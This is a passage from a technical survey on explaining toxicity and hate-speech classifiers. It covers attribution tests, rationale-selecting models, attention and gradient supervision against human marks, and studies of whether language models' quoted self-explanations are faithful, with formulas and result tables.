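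Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran the replacement test on a large scale. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, replaced the group with others of the same kind, and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether the change was larger where attribution methods had given the identity word a more extreme score. For BERT, leave-one-out scores matched the changes best. For Qwen3-4B, a language model prompted to detect hate speech, methods that use the L2 norm worked best. Taking the mean of a gradient's components did much worse, as in the planted-cue tests on BERT. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the sign right.

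The researchers sorted 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race by the size of the gradient norm on the identity word. Changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the upper half, compared with 0.09 in the lower half. A high score on an identity word therefore usually meant that the group affected the prediction, at least for the better methods.

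The replacement test has weaknesses too. A stereotype about women may make no sense, or may not be hateful, when the sentence is about men, in which case a good classifier should change its output. The test can also miss a real effect when a comment contains redundant cues. If a comment mentions both "Muslims" and "mosques" and the classifier reacts to either, replacing only one may change nothing. As with the two-insult problem, the solution is to replace both.

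Attribution scores were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. Wang and colleagues got better results by replacing the group names in a validation set and measuring the change directly, which also often took less computation. They suggest that methods for reducing bias also alter the attribution scores, so the same score can mean different things in different classifiers.

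This matters most when training has penalised the attribution scores, because a classifier could learn to lower a word's score while still relying on the word. Kennedy and colleagues used the *New York Times* articles as an independent check. Wang and colleagues tested directly for this problem in BERT classifiers that they had trained to give identity words low scores. Leave-one-out and most methods based on the L2 norm still identified the biased predictions. Attention became much less reliable, especially when training had penalised attention.

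## Training classifiers to produce better rationales

Researchers can also build the rationale into the classifier instead of extracting it afterwards. One way is to split the model into one part that selects words and another that classifies the comment from those words alone. Another is to penalise an ordinary classifier during training when its attention or gradients are concentrated on words other than those annotators have marked. The split model needs only a label for each comment, while the penalty also requires the marked words.

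### Selecting words before classifying

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. Software uses these probabilities to draw a value $z_t$ for each word, 1 if the word is selected and 0 if not, and passes only the selected words to the classifier. With $y$ as the label and $f(x,z)$ as the classifier's output, training minimises the expected value of

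$$\text{cost} = \big[f(x,z) - y\big]^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ for every selected word. The third adds a penalty of $\lambda_2$ wherever a selected word is next to an unselected one, which favours phrases over scattered words.

With the toy classifier as the second network and the third term left out, selecting both insults in "You stupid idiot" gives a probability of 0.993 and an error of almost 0, while selecting one gives 0.731 and an error of 0.072. With a penalty of 0.05 per selected word, the error and penalty add up to 0.100 for two insults and 0.122 for one, so the selector should mark both. With a penalty of 0.10, the totals are 0.200 and 0.172, so it should mark only one. In the real design, the classifier also adapts to the selector. If it usually receives one insult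 per toxic comment, it will learn to treat one as conclusive, which further reduces the benefit of selecting a second.

The selector either includes a word or leaves it out, so no gradient flows back to it from the classifier. Lei and colleagues get around this by sampling. They draw a selection of words, compute its loss, and multiply the loss by the gradient of the selection's log-probability. Averaged over many samples, the resulting updates shift probability from selections with high loss to those with low loss.

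They tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model and 38% for a linear classifier. Each of the three selected 13% or 14% of the text. This test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct.

### Finding every attack

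A short rationale can mislead a commenter by implying that the insults it leaves unmarked were acceptable. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) therefore changed the split model to find every personal attack in a comment. They trained it on about 100,000 Wikipedia comments with post-level labels. For testing and tuning, 40 students marked the attacks in 1,089 comments. Of the comments with at least one attack, 29% had more than one.

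The main change is an adversary, a second classifier $f_2$ that receives only the words the selector left out and learns to predict the label from them. The selector's cost gets a fourth term:

$$\lambda_3 \big[f_2(x, 1-z) - f_2(x, 0)\big]^2$$

Here $f_2(x,0)$ is the adversary's output when it receives no words. The term is 0 if the leftover words contain no evidence. In the toy example, selecting only "stupid" leaves "You idiot", which has a probability of 0.731, compared with 0.047 for no words. With $\lambda_3 = 1$ this adds 0.468 to the loss. At the higher penalty per word, the loss is now 0.640 for marking one insult and still 0.200 for marking both. The first term of the loss thus rewards sufficiency, and the new term rewards something close to comprehensiveness.

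However, if the selector removes words only from comments with attacks, the adversary can predict the label from the gaps alone. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues gave half of the comments in each training batch the gaps from another comment, pairing the most abusive comments with the least abusive ones.

They also set the bias of the final layer to −2.94, so that the classifier outputs 0.05 for an empty rationale. With random starting weights it would output about 0.5, but a comment without any attacks should score near 0. The toy classifier's bias is similar, at −3. The table compares the marked words with the students' majority marks.

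| System | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network with LIME | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Original split model | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Split model with default output of 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Split model with default output and adversary | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

All four systems classified about 95% of comments correctly, so improving the rationales did not reduce accuracy. The default output improved precision and the adversary improved recall, which brought the model's performance close to that of an average student.

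The adversary does not seem to have helped the selector find many new attacks, though. The share of attacks with at least one marked word was 86% without the adversary and 87% with it, so most of the extra recall came from marking more words in attacks the selector had already found. One reason is that the selector was already marking more than it needed to. Without the adversary, deleting a marked phrase would have lowered the training loss in 65% of cases. Carton and colleagues think the selector marked extra phrases because missing one of the few that mattered would have raised the loss a lot.

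### Is the split model faithful by construction?

Jain and Wallace had disputed the value of attention with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) the four worked together on FRESH, a simpler split model whose two parts are trained separately. FRESH scores each word using attention or gradients, keeps the highest-scoring words, and trains a new classifier to predict the post-level label from these snippets. According to the paper, the snippet is a faithful explanation even if the word scores are not, because the new classifier received no other text.

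This is true of the second part. If the snippet is "stupid idiot", the new classifier cannot have used "You". But words outside the snippet can still affect the decision by changing which words the first part selects.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the selector decides on the label itself, then selects the first word of the text if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. For toxicity, it could select "You" from "You stupid idiot" and "You are" from "You are right". The classifier can then predict the label by counting the words, so its accuracy depends entirely on the selector's decision, which the rationale does not explain.

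Comparing these rationales with human marks would quickly expose the trick. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a failure that is harder to notice. A selector predicts that a review is negative because it contains the word "Iran", then selects "disappointed" as the rationale. The classifier gets the right label from "disappointed", which looks like a good reason but isn't the word the selector's prediction was based on.

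The same could happen with the identity words discussed earlier. A selector that has learned to associate "gay" with toxicity might select "disgusting" from "As a gay man, I find this disgusting", but nothing from the same sentence with "tall" in place of "gay". The classifier then receives "disgusting" only from comments that the selector has treated as toxic, so it learns to treat the word as conclusive evidence of toxicity. A platform would tell the commenter that "disgusting" was the reason. Swapping "gay" for "tall" and running both parts again would reveal the problem, but someone who saw only the highlight would have no reason to try this.

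Even without any cheating, the selector in the model by Carton and colleagues makes much of the decision, because it should mark little or nothing in a harmless comment, and an empty rationale automatically scores 0.05. Explaining why the model flagged a comment therefore largely means explaining why the selector marked anything, which we can't learn from the marked words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* argues that accepting a rationale without knowing why the model selected it is no different from accepting an ordinary classifier's prediction at face value.

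When the parts are trained separately, as in FRESH, the selector is not rewarded for encoding information for the second classifier in its choice of words. This does not fully solve the problem of "gay" and "disgusting". If the word scores are gradients of the predicted class, they depend on the first classifier's prediction from the whole text, and they may favour words that support that prediction.

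Other fixes also help only in part. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) adds noise between the selector and the classifier during training. It reports more plausible rationales and better accuracy on several tasks, with faithfulness the same or better. Noise presumably makes codes such as the number of words less reliable, but "disgusting" would still reach the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed reversing the order, as *This Reads Like That* (2023) explains. The model first classifies the full text, and software then adds words to the rationale until those words alone produce the same prediction. This at least does not present the rationale as the only thing the model read, but in the toy classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the software would stop adding words after one insult.

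### Training attention on marked words

The second design needs marked words for training, and most of the work in English uses HateXplain. The HateXplain researchers turned each annotator's marks into zeros and ones, averaged them over the annotators, and used a softmax to convert the averages into target weights $a^*_i$ that sum to 1. They then added a cross-entropy penalty for attention weights $a_i$ that differ from the target:

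$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \lambda \sum_i a^*_i \log a_i$$

Kim, Lee and Sohn took a less direct route in 2022 with masked rationale prediction. Before BERT learns to classify posts, it practises guessing human marks. For each token, the network receives the usual embedding plus a second one that encodes whether people marked the token. Software replaces some of these second embeddings with zeros, and BERT learns to predict the hidden marks. Only the hidden positions, $M$, count towards the loss:

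$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{marks}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if people marked token $i$ and 0 otherwise. BERT then trains on the post-level labels in the usual way, without any penalty on its attention.

Supervised rational attention, the 2025 method by Eilertsen and colleagues, penalises the squared difference between attention and the majority's marks. For a post of $n$ tokens,

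$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - r_i)^2$$

The penalty applies only to hateful or offensive posts that have marks. Attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot match two marks of 1 each, and the error is lowest when each marked word gets 0.5. For "You stupid idiot" with both insults marked, an even split between them gives an average squared error of 0.167, while putting all the attention on "idiot" gives 0.333. The penalty therefore counteracts attention's tendency to concentrate on one insult.

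The table shows the scores that Eilertsen and colleagues report. Every row uses attention as the explanation. Macro F1 is the average F1 over the labels "hateful", "offensive" and "normal".

| Classifier | Macro F1 | Token F1 against human marks | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, ordinary training | 0.614 | 0.369 | 0.278 |
| Recurrent network, HateXplain penalty | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.281 |
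| BERT, ordinary training | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.447 |
| BERT, HateXplain penalty | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.424 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.479 |
| BERT, supervised rational attention | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.417 |

The HateXplain penalty made the recurrent network's attention agree better with human rationales but had the opposite effect on BERT. BERT has many attention heads, so the result may depend on which heads the researchers trained and which they displayed.

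Eilertsen and colleagues train and display only head 7 in layer 8. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 100, its token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678. The low starting point makes the improvement look larger than it is, because this head agrees poorly with people before training, while HateXplain reported 0.497 for ordinary BERT. A small $\alpha$ is enough for most of the gain, since 0.05 already gives 0.540. At $\alpha$ = 10, the setting in the table, about 94% of the tokens the head highlights were also marked by people, but it misses 42% of the tokens people marked.

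The faithfulness results are less encouraging. The comprehensiveness of 0.417 is lower than LIME's on ordinary BERT (0.436) and on BERT with the HateXplain penalty (0.500), though higher than LIME's on the recurrent network with attention (0.308). The difference is much larger in Portuguese, where supervised attention has a comprehensiveness of 0.454, while LIME and SHAP reach 0.909 and 0.846 on an ordinary classifier built from the same pre-trained network. Supervised attention agrees better with people, with a token F1 of 0.745 compared with 0.670 for LIME and 0.683 for SHAP. Eilertsen and colleagues do not report the comprehensiveness of the same head at $\alpha$ = 0, so it is unclear whether the training lowered it.

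### Training gradients without human marks

*ToxiTrace* trains gradients instead of attention, and it gets the marks from a language model. The method has four steps:

1. Train a Chinese classifier on post-level labels.
2. Compute its word scores for the toxic training texts and run the two-way scan to get candidate spans.
3. Give each text and its candidates to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corrects the boundaries and adds spans that the scan missed.
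4. Continue training, with penalties for small gradients inside the marked spans and large gradients outside them.

The penalties use the length of the gradient of the log-probability, $g_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log p(y \mid x) \rVert_2$. With $P$ as the set of marked tokens and $N$ as the others, the first penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} \max(0,\; g_j - g_i + 1)$$

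It is 0 if every marked token's gradient is longer than every other token's by at least 1. If "idiot" has a gradient of length 2 and "You" has one of length 1.5, the pair adds 0.5. The second penalty pushes marked tokens towards a high target $t$ and the others below a low limit $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{range}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \max(0,\; t - g_i) + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \max(0,\; g_j - \tau)\right]$$

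The target is 1.1 times the longest gradient in the text, with a cap of 10 that never took effect. The limit is the 15th percentile of the gradients.

There is also a contrastive loss. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes two arguments for each text, one that it is toxic and one that it is normal. Training pulls the vector for the text towards the argument that fits and away from opposing arguments about other texts. The total is

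$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + 0.8\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{range}}) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The table compares the resulting spans with human marks on the 2,533 Chinese test texts. The methods in the first five rows explain a RoBERTa classifier trained only on post-level labels. The times are for the whole test set.

| System | Overlap F1 | Character F1 | Time |
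|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.5 | 33.2 | 42 seconds |
| LIME | 38.5 | 47.9 | 27 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 59.1 | 49.9 | 1.2 hours |
| Gradients, top 15% | 52.3 | 43.0 | 2 minutes |
| Gradients, two-way scan | 65.1 | 55.2 | 2 minutes |
| Tagger trained on a language model's spans | 56.7 | 53.1 | 1 minute |
| RoBERTa with ToxiTrace training, two-way scan | 77.9 | 77.6 | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model | 77.9 | 74.7 | 15 minutes |
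| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 79.7 | 1.5 hours |

ToxiTrace comes within about two points of Gemini, which supplied its training marks, on character F1, and takes far less time. The paper reports an F1 of 77.6 for ToxiTrace, but the precision and recall it gives imply about 76. This hardly changes the comparison.

Removing only the gradient penalties lowers overlap F1 from 77.9 to 65.2, about the same as for the ordinary classifier. Removing only the contrastive loss lowers it to 75.2, and training the classifier on its own candidate spans instead of Gemini's corrected ones lowers it to 72.0. So about half of the improvement comes from reinforcing what the classifier already highlighted, which requires no outside information about which words are toxic. Gemini's corrections mainly help the classifier find more spans, raising recall from 66% to 86% but lowering precision from 80% to 71%.

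### What the classifier uses and what it displays

Training a classifier to match human highlights could make it rely on the words that people consider toxic, or it could change only the classifier's highlights and not how it decides. The second outcome is a serious possibility for attention, because the standard BERT network has 144 heads and Eilertsen and colleagues penalise only one. That head can learn to match the human highlights while the decision depends on the other 143.

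Several of their results fit this explanation. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 100, the head's attention changed completely, but macro F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend. All 12 heads in layer 8 could learn to follow the marks about equally well, with token F1 between 0.648 and 0.657. In one post where the writer uses a reclaimed slur about a friend, the trained head puts 99% of its attention on the slur, yet the classifier correctly labels the post as not offensive.

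Another example compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Training moved the attention to the comparison, as intended, and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%. But the classifier still gave "offensive" a probability of 60%, so the highlighted words are good reasons for a label it did not choose. One post also cannot show whether the attention penalty caused the rise.

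A better test is to apply a different attribution method, such as LIME, to the same classifiers before and after training. If training makes a classifier rely more on the marked words, LIME's rationales should also match human rationales more closely. Eilertsen and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they report the scores needed to make it for the HateXplain penalty. Each cell gives the score without the penalty, then with it.

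| Network | Explanation | AUPRC against human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 0.643 / 0.841 | 0.278 / 0.281 | −0.001 / 0.039 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.650 / 0.685 | 0.308 / 0.343 | −0.075 / −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.778 / 0.626 | 0.447 / 0.424 | 0.057 / 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.747 / 0.722 | 0.436 / 0.500 | 0.008 / 0.004 |

In the recurrent network, attention moved much closer to the human marks, but LIME's scores changed only slightly. This suggests that training mostly changed what attention highlighted rather than how the classifier made decisions. In BERT, attention and LIME were about equally comprehensive before training. Afterwards, LIME was clearly more comprehensive and attention had a much worse sufficiency score, so attention had become a poorer guide to the classifier's decisions than LIME, which was not itself trained.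 Some of the differences in the table may reflect variation between training runs, but attention and LIME were at least compared on the same classifier.

Gradients are harder to separate from the decision than one head's attention, because they measure how the output responds to changes in the input, but they only cover tiny changes. The toy classifier is so confident about "You stupid idiot" that the gradient of its log-probability is 0.027 for each insult, far below the margin of 1 that ToxiTrace requires. A neural network could reach that margin by becoming very sensitive to small changes in the embedding of "idiot", without depending more on whether the word is there.

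*ToxiTrace* therefore tests a large change by masking the extracted spans in another Chinese dataset and measuring how far the predicted probability of toxicity falls. The probability consistently fell further for the classifier trained with ToxiTrace than for the ordinary one. Masking the same number of random tokens slightly raised the ToxiTrace classifier's average probability, from 0.887 to 0.902, so the fall was not just a reaction to missing text.

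This is decent evidence that the trained classifier uses the words it highlights, but weaker evidence that training made it use them more. Judging by precision and recall on the span-labelled texts, the trained classifier marks roughly a quarter more text than the ordinary one, and masking more text will usually cause a larger fall. The random control masks as many tokens as the trained classifier highlights, but the comparison with the ordinary classifier isn't adjusted for the amount of text masked.

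Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on identity words had a clearer effect, reducing false alarms on news articles in most of their experiments. It applied to scores that measure how much the output changes when a word is hidden. A network can hardly lower such a score without changing how it responds to altered text. Researchers who want to change what a classifier relies on should probably train on such scores instead of attention weights, and then check the result with a method not used in training.

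### Annotators who disagree

Researchers using these training methods must also decide whose marks to follow. Muscato and colleagues retrained supervised rational attention and masked rationale prediction with several versions of the marks. The usual version keeps the words that a majority marked. Others keep every word that any annotator marked, or a random sample of words. A graded version gives each word a value based on how many annotators marked it, and also replaces the single label for the post with the annotators' votes. The table shows the results for supervised rational attention on HateXplain.

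| Marks used in training | Macro F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | 0.442 |
| Any annotator | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | 0.509 |
| Random sample | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Graded | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | 0.386 |

The random sample presumably comes from words that annotators had marked, because training on arbitrary words could hardly produce a token F1 of 0.635. Graded marks gave the best agreement with people but the lowest soft comprehensiveness. Across about ten training set-ups, the correlation between AUPRC and soft comprehensiveness was −0.28 on HateXplain and −0.12 on the Portuguese dataset. With so few set-ups, neither value is distinguishable from zero, but they give no support to the idea that more plausible rationales are more faithful. Muscato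 and colleagues also used only one random seed, and comprehensiveness varied by about 0.02 between the runs of Eilertsen and colleagues, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

Graded marks can preserve a minority's view. For one post about immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive". The classifier trained on majority marks highlighted six words and predicted "hate speech". A classifier trained on graded marks predicted "offensive" with a probability of 0.7. It highlighted nine words, including "refugees" and "idiot", which only the third annotator had marked. Over the whole English dataset, the two classifiers had almost the same accuracy (0.696 and 0.687), but their rationales had an average overlap (IOU) of only 0.42.

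The researchers also asked five people to rate 40 of the graded classifier's rationales and found little agreement. One question was how well the highlights reflected what had influenced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that people cannot judge this by looking, so the ratings are better evidence of how convincing the highlights are than of their faithfulness.

### Differences between targeted groups

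An average score can hide the fact that rationales match human marks better in posts about some groups than in posts about others. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured this on HateXplain for eight groups. They computed AUPRC for every post with marks, averaged it for each targeted group $g$ to get $\mu_g$, and took the difference between the best and worst groups:

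$$\text{gap} = \max_g \mu_g - \min_g \mu_g$$

With integrated gradients on ordinary BERT, the average was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. The paper gives the gap as 0.08, although these figures differ by 0.11.

To reduce the gap, they added two parts to a RoBERTa classifier. One predicts which tokens people marked. The other is an adversary that learns to predict the targeted group from the post's vector, while the rest of the network learns to make this difficult:

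$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{marks}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$$

The adversary minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$ as usual. Training reverses the sign of this loss's gradient before passing it to the shared network, so the network learns to increase the adversary's error. The table shows what each part contributed.

| Training | AUPRC, integrated gradients | Gap | AUPRC, SHAP | Gap |
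|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-level labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| With human marks | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| With group adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

Training on human marks mostly improved agreement with people, and the adversary mostly reduced the gap. The penalties did not apply directly to integrated gradients or SHAP, but both methods still agreed with people slightly better, by 0.03, after training on human marks. LIME improved by about the same amount on the recurrent network with the HateXplain penalty. The improvement in integrated gradients and SHAP suggests that such training can slightly change what a classifier uses to make its decision.

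These figures need some caution because the paper gives the accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa as 0.692 in one table and 0.748 in another. That difference is larger than any that the new training produced in the comparison above. Talukdar and colleagues also point out that the estimates for small groups, such as refugees, are less reliable.

The gap also depends on the human marks. Annotators may mark posts about some groups less consistently than others, which could lower agreement for those groups even if the attribution method described the classifier correctly.

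## Asking a language model which words were toxic

A platform that labels comments with a language model can also ask the model which words led to the label. For example, the model might label "You stupid idiot" as toxic, then list "stupid" and "idiot" when asked for the reason. This takes one more request and needs no attribution scores or threshold.

The answer looks like an extracted rationale, but it comes about differently. An attribution method measures how the classifier's output depends on each word. A language model writes one token after another, so it generates a label $y$ from the comment $x$, and then a quotation $q$ from the comment and the label:

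$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad q \sim p(q \mid x, y)$$

The same network produces the label $y$ and the quotation $q$, so $q$ could in principle reflect how the model got from $x$ to $y$, but no step derives $q$ from that process. The model has also learned from human writing which words people call toxic, and it can give a sensible answer from that knowledge alone. If a model flags "As a gay man, I find this disgusting" because of "gay", it may well quote "disgusting", the word most people would pick if they had to find a toxic one.

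What the quoted words can explain depends on where the label came from. There are three common arrangements:

- **Self-explanation.** A model labels a comment and quotes the words behind its own label.
- **Span marking.** A model marks the toxic words in text that a person or another classifier has already labelled toxic.
- **Supplying rationales.** A model lists the relevant words, and a smaller classifier learns from them and makes the decisions.

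### Marking spans in text already labelled toxic

The spans a language model marks as toxic can be useful even though they aren't faithful to any decision, since the model made none. *CANS* (2026), a method for steering language models through their neurons, includes a typical prompt, which gives the model a text with another classifier's label and probability and tells it not to change the label. If no toxic expression stands out, the model must still select "a meaningful contextual fragment". The model therefore returns a span even when the classifier was wrong, and *CANS* warns that such a fragment need not be toxic.

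*Something Just Like TRuST* measured how well language models do this in English. Students marked toxic spans in texts from several existing datasets, and the models marked spans in the toxic texts from a test set of 982 texts. The last column gives F1 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
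| SpanBERT, trained on span-level labels | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o marked too much text, while Claude and the larger Llama marked too little. This is probably due in part to differing conventions about how much to mark. SpanBERT had learned from training data how the students marked text, including that they marked the whole sentence in about a third of cases, whereas the language models had only a prompt. One or two worked examples improved the results of Claude and the Llama models, but they still did not outperform SpanBERT.

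In the Chinese comparison in *ToxiTrace*, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked toxic spans about as well as the specially trained classifier, but they had the advantage of being told that every text was toxic. Without fine-tuning, language models were worse than a classifier at deciding whether a text was toxic. On COLD, a Chinese dataset of offensive language, Qwen3-8B was right on 74.0% of texts and GPT-4o on 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025. A platform could reasonably use a small classifier to decide whether a text is toxic and a language model to highlight the toxic words, but it could not then present the highlights as the classifier's reasons.

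### Supplying rationales to a smaller classifier

*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) tried to connect the language model to the classifier by using the language model's output as an input to the classifier. GPT-3.5 lists the rationales, derogatory terms and swear words in a post. BERT turns the list into one vector, and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on posts from suspended Reddit communities, turns the full post into another. A small network then classifies the post from both vectors.

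The design borrows from FRESH, the split model whose classifier reads only the selected snippet. Here the classifier also reads the whole post, so it can base its decision on words that GPT-3.5 never listed. Nirmal and colleagues nevertheless call the result faithful by construction, and leave better tests of faithfulness to future work. On four of five datasets, accuracy with the lists was within a point of HateBERT's without them, and on the fifth, from Twitter, it rose from 56% to 64%. We would expect the four small differences if the classifier mostly ignored the lists. One could test this by giving it the list from a different post and checking whether its output changes.

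The lists can also pass GPT-3.5's own verdict to the classifier, because the prompt tells GPT-3.5 to answer "non-hateful" if it finds nothing. The classifier may then be relying on that verdict, and the quoted words do not explain how GPT-3.5 reached it.

On HateXplain, GPT-3.5's lists agreed fairly well with human rationales. After the researchers removed stop words, on average 60% of the words in either the list or the rationale were in both. But for one hateful tweet, GPT-3.5 listed "black" and "muslims" as derogatory language. A classifier trained on such lists could learn to rely on identity words, which Kennedy and colleagues had tried to train classifiers not to do.

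### Removing the words a model quotes

Removal tests work on self-explanations too. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a version that needs no probabilities and so works on models that return only text:

1. Ask the model to classify the text. The prompt mentions that words may be missing, and allows the answer "unknown".
2. Ask for the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
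3. Replace those words with the marker [REDACTED].
4. Start a new session and repeat the prompt from step 1 with the redacted text. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

The new session matters because the model could otherwise be responding to its earlier answers instead of the redacted text.

Madsen and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on film reviews, questions about short passages, and entailment between sentences, but not on toxicity. The results depended heavily on the model and the task. The word lists from the largest Llama 2 model were faithful for entailment and for one of the two question sets, but not for film reviews. On those, the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. The researchers conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general. They discarded every text that the model had misclassified,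 though a moderator most needs an explanation in those cases.

When applied to toxicity, the test again has a problem with comments that contain two insults. Suppose a model behaves like the toy classifier and quotes only "idiot" from "You stupid idiot". With "idiot" redacted, the label stays "toxic" at a threshold of 0.5, so the explanation fails even though "idiot" contributed to the label. Quoting the entire comment would pass. The redaction marker may also be less neutral here than in a film review, since "You [REDACTED]" looks like a censored insult.

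*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) limited the explanation to one word, which prevents a model from passing the test by quoting the whole text. It tested Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2, on tweets labelled for sentiment. Redacting the word that the 7B model named changed the model's label in 12.4% of cases, while redacting the word with the highest leave-one-out score changed it in 34.2%.

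The first figure should be judged against the second. With two possible labels, if any single word can change the label, the word with the largest effect will change it. So no single word could change the label in about two thirds of the tweets. In the rest, the word the model chose changed it a little over a third of the time.

Doi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to name the word that leave-one-out had found. On new tweets, the share of label changes rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the 7B model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the 13B model. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead made almost no difference. However, the 7B model got worse on news topics. A model trained this way is predicting the result of an attribution method, so running the method itself would be safer for any comment that matters.

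### Self-explanations of hate speech labels

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, applied a removal test to hate speech. They asked seven language models for a label and an explanation, masked the words that the explanation had quoted from the post, and measured the change in the model's probability of "hateful":

$$\text{quotation faithfulness} = \begin{cases} |p_{\text{orig}} - p_{\text{mask}}| & \text{if the model predicted "hateful"} \\ 1 - |p_{\text{orig}} - p_{\text{mask}}| & \text{if it predicted "non-hateful"} \end{cases}$$

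The score is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the entire post. The table gives averages on two datasets.

| Model | HateXplain | HateCheck | Accuracy on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.677 | 0.813 | 92.2% |
| Llama 8B | 0.640 | 0.751 | 92.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.607 | 0.632 | 83.2% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.447 | 0.554 | 83.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.365 | 0.334 | 85.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.294 | 0.096 | 70.4% |
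| Mistral 7B | 0.195 | 0.156 | 85.3% |

Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B were about equally accurate on HateCheck, but masking the words they quoted affected Qwen far more. Gemma 27B scored lower on faithfulness than Gemma 9B. So neither accuracy nor size is a good guide to whether a model's quotations can be trusted.

The averages are hard to interpret beyond that, because they combine posts the model called hateful with posts it called non-hateful. A model that predicts "non-hateful" and quotes "the" gets a score near 1, since masking "the" changes nothing. GPT-4o scored 0.850 on HASOC, another hate speech dataset, with a classification F1 of only 0.320, which suggests that it called most posts non-hateful and got high scores as a result. Separate averages for the two predictions would solve this.

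Hu and Lee report that their score agrees with three annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another. But the annotators relied on reading to judge whether a quotation had influenced the prediction, so their agreement with the score is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

Changing a word instead of masking it can reveal what a self-explanation leaves out. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent language models from Chinese developers on 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four had balanced accuracy above 95%, but one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as an attack on a group, but not the same sentence about women, which it called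 "personal dislike toward a specific individual".

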